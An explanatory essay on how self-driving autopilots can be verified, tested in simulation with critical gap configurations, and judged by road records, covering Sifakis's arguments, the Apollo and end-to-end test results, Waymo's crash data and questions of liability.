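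Another approach, which Wing associates with Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the behaviour of the whole car. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but engineers can easily require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. They can then work backwards to find the perception errors that could make the car break that requirement. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may be harmless if the car brakes for both, while overlooking either could be fatal.

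In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, proposed a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. They want developers to supply a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a proof that the system meets the specification under that model. This closely resembles Sifakis's own list of what a proof requires. Sifakis expects weaker guarantees because these things are missing, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues treat supplying them as a research task.

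Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues made the most recent proposal, and they concede the most to Sifakis. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), they write that directly verifying large models faces severe problems of scale and specification. They would instead surround the models with parts that engineers can check. The perception component would have to produce an explicit description of the scene, including how uncertain it is, and report "unknown" when it cannot tell. A monitor would watch the learned controller and switch to a simpler, verified one if it detected danger.

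This is close to the hybrid design that Sifakis and Harel proposed, so the two sides disagree less about architecture than their language suggests. It also has the same weakness. If the perception network mistakenly classifies a road as empty with high confidence, nothing triggers the monitor to intervene unless it has another source of information. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description of the scene.

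### When AI writes the proofs

In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of difficult mathematical theorems, and computers checked them. The same abilities could make verification much cheaper, because much of its cost has always been skilled labour, from the handwritten proofs of the 1970s to today's verifiers.

The competition offers some direct evidence. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, which builds on years of research. Ladner and colleagues, including Bak, recorded no wrong answers from it.

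A verifier can do well in a competition and still make mistakes. Some tools written by human experts gave wrong answers or failed to supply valid counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. It is safer for a verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou already produces such proofs, and that researchers have built a checker in a language that lets them prove the checker itself correct. The checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs from every tool. With a reliable checker, it would no longer matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

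There is a limit to how much easier proofs can become. Because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, some true properties of networks have no short proof for even the most intelligent system to find, unless the widely held conjecture in complexity theory that NP differs from coNP is false. Developers can still train networks that are easier to verify, or split a system into smaller parts.

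Even if proofs become easier to produce, specifications may still be incomplete. Zheng and colleagues expect AI models to help with this too, by extracting requirements from documents and pointing out missing assumptions. They insist that engineers check the draft specifications against the system's requirements and its observed behaviour. If a draft leaves out children who run into the road from behind a parked van, the car can still hit a child even when the proof is correct.

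## Tests in simulation and records from the road

Sifakis believes that engineers can only test self-driving systems, so he has worked with Changwen Li, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to improve the tests. Many developers test an autopilot in a simulator by making other vehicles do dangerous things and counting the crashes. A crash shows a fault in the autopilot only if a better autopilot could have avoided it, and often the other vehicle is to blame. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 192 simulated accidents in which the surrounding vehicles caused 151. In another experiment, the surrounding vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

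### Tests with a known safe answer

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues therefore calculate each test from what the car can physically do. They distinguish three driving situations:

- On the open road, no junction is in view and the car only has to watch what is in front of it.
- In merging, the car joins a road or lane where other traffic has priority. This includes changing lanes.
- In crossing, the car drives across a junction with traffic lights or a yield sign.

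They don't test the open road separately, because it is the easiest situation and the other two situations largely cover it. They rely on Bozga and Sifakis's safe-by-design result to extend their conclusions from single situations to whole journeys.

A typical test involves the car under test, a second car arriving on the priority road, and a third stopped further along the route. The car under test can wait or go. If it goes, it must stay clear of the arriving car and still be able to stop behind the stationary one. The team works out each autopilot's braking distance and how fast it can accelerate, then calculates the smallest gaps at which going is safe. It calls the cases with these gaps critical configurations. Each test starts far enough from the junction for the car to stop, so waiting is always safe.

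Take Apollo, the open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu, as it approaches a main road with a limit of 80 km/h. It is doing 5 metres per second and needs 6.1 metres to stop, so the test begins 6.1 metres before the merging point. If it accelerates, it gets there in about 1.1 seconds. Meanwhile the arriving car covers 24.6 metres, and it then needs another 59.5 metres to stop behind the car that has pulled out. The smallest safe gap is therefore

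24.6 + 59.5 = 84.1 metres.

The stationary car must also be at least 7.6 metres beyond the merging point, so that Apollo can stop behind it.

The team varied both gaps between 0 and 320 metres, with extra tests around the values where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. In this example, Apollo waited at a gap of 84.1 metres and merged safely at 90 metres or more, provided there was some room beyond the merging point.

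Apollo did worse from a standstill at the merging point, where the calculated gap is 59.5 metres. With the arriving car 90 metres away, Apollo merged safely if the stationary car was 5 to 30 metres ahead, and waited if it was 35 to 85 metres ahead. With 90 metres or more of free road ahead, Apollo set off just as the arriving car reached the merging point, and hit that car in the side. All eight of Apollo's merging accidents happened this way.

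### Four conventional autopilots

The other three autopilots were Autoware, which is also open-source driving software, and the ones built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL. The totals for each, added up from the results of Li and colleagues, are:

| Autopilot | Tests | Accidents | Safety-rule violations | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 517 | 667 software failures, 212 blockages |
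| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 | None |
| Carla | 3,294 | 395 | 348 | None |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 803 | 482 | None |

Of the 14,506 tests, 27 percent revealed a defect. The tests concentrate on the hardest decisions, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the autopilots would fail on the road. Defects were most common at crossings with a yield sign, where they appeared in half the tests. Autoware had no defects in the 381 lane-change tests because it always waited instead of changing lanes, even when it had plenty of room.

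The simulator gave these autopilots the exact positions and speeds of the other cars, so perception errors can't explain the failures. The autopilots were technical systems in Sifakis's sense, with precise rules for their behavior, and they still broke those rules. Their failures are evidence of poor engineering more than of any limit specific to neural networks.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

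Engineers like worst-case tests because a single pass also covers many easier cases. A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes can also carry 20. Similarly, an autopilot that merges safely into a gap of 84 metres should manage one of 120 metres. The team calls an autopilot rational if it is consistent in this way. For a rational autopilot, a few passes near the critical gaps would show that it can pass all the easier tests too.

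In his September 2026 article, Sifakis writes that AI driving agents are not rational and cites the 2024 study, which includes no end-to-end systems. The evidence about those systems comes from two papers published in 2025. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, the last of which uses a large language model. These systems had to work from simulated sensor data. The team ran every test five times because the simulator can produce different data for the same situation.

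In one test, InterFuser merged from a standstill while another car was approaching from 15 metres away. All five runs were safe when a stationary car was 200 metres beyond the merging point. When the stationary car was 240 metres away, which should be easier, one run in five ended in a crash because the approaching car, also under autopilot control, failed to stop behind the car that had merged. At a slightly smaller gap, five runs of the same test produced four different outcomes, two of them collisions.

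*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li and colleagues, combines the results for all eight autopilots. Five of them, Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, failed some tests after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of tests in the affected situations. Those shares are small, but they mean that passing the worst case does not guarantee passing easier ones. Testers would have to check the easier cases too. They would also have to repeat each test, because a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of five.

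Worst-case tests are still a good way to find defects. Across the eight autopilots, failures were most frequent when the vehicle switched from waiting to going. Transfuser failed at this point in 71.5 percent of its tests at yield-sign crossings.

A successful run can also reveal little about the states the car passed through. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Once it has slowed to 15 metres per second during that run, it needs only another 20.4 metres. But if the test starts at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres, because it applies the brakes gradually and is not already braking when the test begins. Testers could include the current braking rate in their description of the state, but they would then have one more quantity to vary. Similarly, the Carla autopilot passed a test at a yield sign, then crashed when the team restarted it from a point partway through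 the same run.

It's hard to say what these results mean for commercial robotaxis. The end-to-end systems were research models with top speeds of 14 to 23 km/h, and the Carla autopilot normally supplies background traffic for simulations. In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues address the objection that companies build their autopilots with much more care by replying that their results agree with observations from real roads. Even if they do, that doesn't show how often a commercial autopilot would fail these tests. To find out, a company would have to run them or let outsiders do so.

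### How much driving would be enough?

The other way to judge commercial vehicles is by their record. Sifakis wants about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

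e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁸ this gives 300 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for about 3.4 years without a failure. The software would also have to stay the same, since any update might introduce new faults.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same calculation for a less demanding target, the death rate of human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table compares the two targets, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

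| Target | Rate per hour | Driving needed without a failure | Time for 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers (deaths) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 million hours, or 275 million miles | 38 days |
| Sifakis (failures) | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours, or 9 billion miles | 3.4 years |

Sifakis's target is about 33 times stricter even if every failure kills someone, and stricter still if he also counts failures that don't.

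Showing that robotaxis are safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent lower death rate. Human drivers would cause about 120 deaths over that distance and the safer fleet about 96. Over much shorter distances, chance could easily hide the difference.

Distance driven is also a crude measure of what a car has faced on the road. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges at constant speed without checking for traffic. If another car arrives at the same speed and the danger zone extends five metres either side of the merging point, the two collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. Most of the time, the merging car avoids a collision. The team would rather count the conflicts a car has faced and record how each one ended.

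### The robotaxi record

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same places addresses part of this problem, because both face similar traffic. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published such a comparison in 2025 in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

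These are large differences, and the results passed peer review, but the researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed. The record is also too short to compare death rates, because at the human rate one would expect only 0.6 deaths over that distance. At 30 miles per hour, the distance equals 1.9 million hours of driving, less than 1 percent of what Sifakis's target requires.

Crash statistics also leave out cars that cause trouble by stopping. Sifakis mentions robotaxis that block ambulances and police cars, and a fleet that blocked an intersection for hours. For the latter he cites an article about the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped. He blames the cars' optimisation algorithms, each of which followed its own logic. Waymo instead said that at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, its cars sometimes asked for confirmation before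 proceeding, and the requests piled up. On either account the trouble came from many cars acting at once, so tests with three cars, like those of Sifakis's own team, would not have found it.

### Safer than human drivers

There is a strong case for accepting robotaxis once they are safer than human drivers. Passengers who can't take a robotaxi will mostly travel with a human driver, who also falls far short of Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸. If robotaxis prevent most serious injuries, keeping them off the road until they reach that target will lead to injuries that could have been avoided.

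In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues reply that such comparisons may overlook cases where an autopilot fails and a person would have succeeded. If robotaxis prevented 80 out of 100 serious crashes but caused five new ones, serious crashes would fall by 75 percent, even though any attentive driver would have avoided the five new ones.

This is a good reason to search for such cases and fix them, but a much weaker reason to keep the cars off the road, because the 80 prevented crashes matter too. Kusano and colleagues' breakdown by type of crash helps with the search, although a figure for all pedestrian crashes is still an average. Sifakis's caution is more justified where robotaxis have no record yet, such as in a city with snow and unfamiliar junctions, because nobody knows what the average would be there.

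### Who decides, and who pays

In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper, at the launch of a robotaxi research project, Sifakis said that simulated mileage means little unless companies disclose which scenarios, weather conditions and system configurations it covers (吴, 2026, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*). He added that a car may perform single manoeuvres reliably and still fail when it has to combine them. This caveat also applies to his own test method, because the theorem that joins the situations together holds only for autopilots that meet certain assumptions.

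Sifakis called it unacceptable for a system's developers to decide whether it is safe, and rejected assessment bodies set up by AI companies. By that standard, Waymo's study can't settle whether its system is safe, however careful the study is. He wants independent regulators, and he wants developers and manufacturers to be liable for the harm their systems cause, even when those systems act autonomously or unpredictably.

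The day before, Sifakis had made a similar argument at a conference. 蒋 (2026) reports for Jiemian News, in *图灵奖得主斯发基斯：AI自我演化叙事的背后，是公司利益与责任规避*, that Sifakis said talk of AI evolving by itself gives companies an excuse to deploy systems beyond safe limits and to avoid responsibility. He called for global regulation and criticised the United States for preferring self-regulation.

Sifakis nevertheless opposes slowing down AI development for the sake of safety. He told 吴 that the issue is who is responsible, and that nobody should use a system that isn't safe enough. If AI components can't reach 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, as he maintains, this rule would still keep them out of safety-critical tasks while research continued without slowing down.

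Liability applies only after someone has been hurt, although the prospect of paying may make developers more careful beforehand. It also requires evidence about who was at fault. Sifakis's test method could help provide that evidence in court, because an investigator could use a car's speed, its braking limits and the gaps around it to calculate whether the autopilot still had a safe option.
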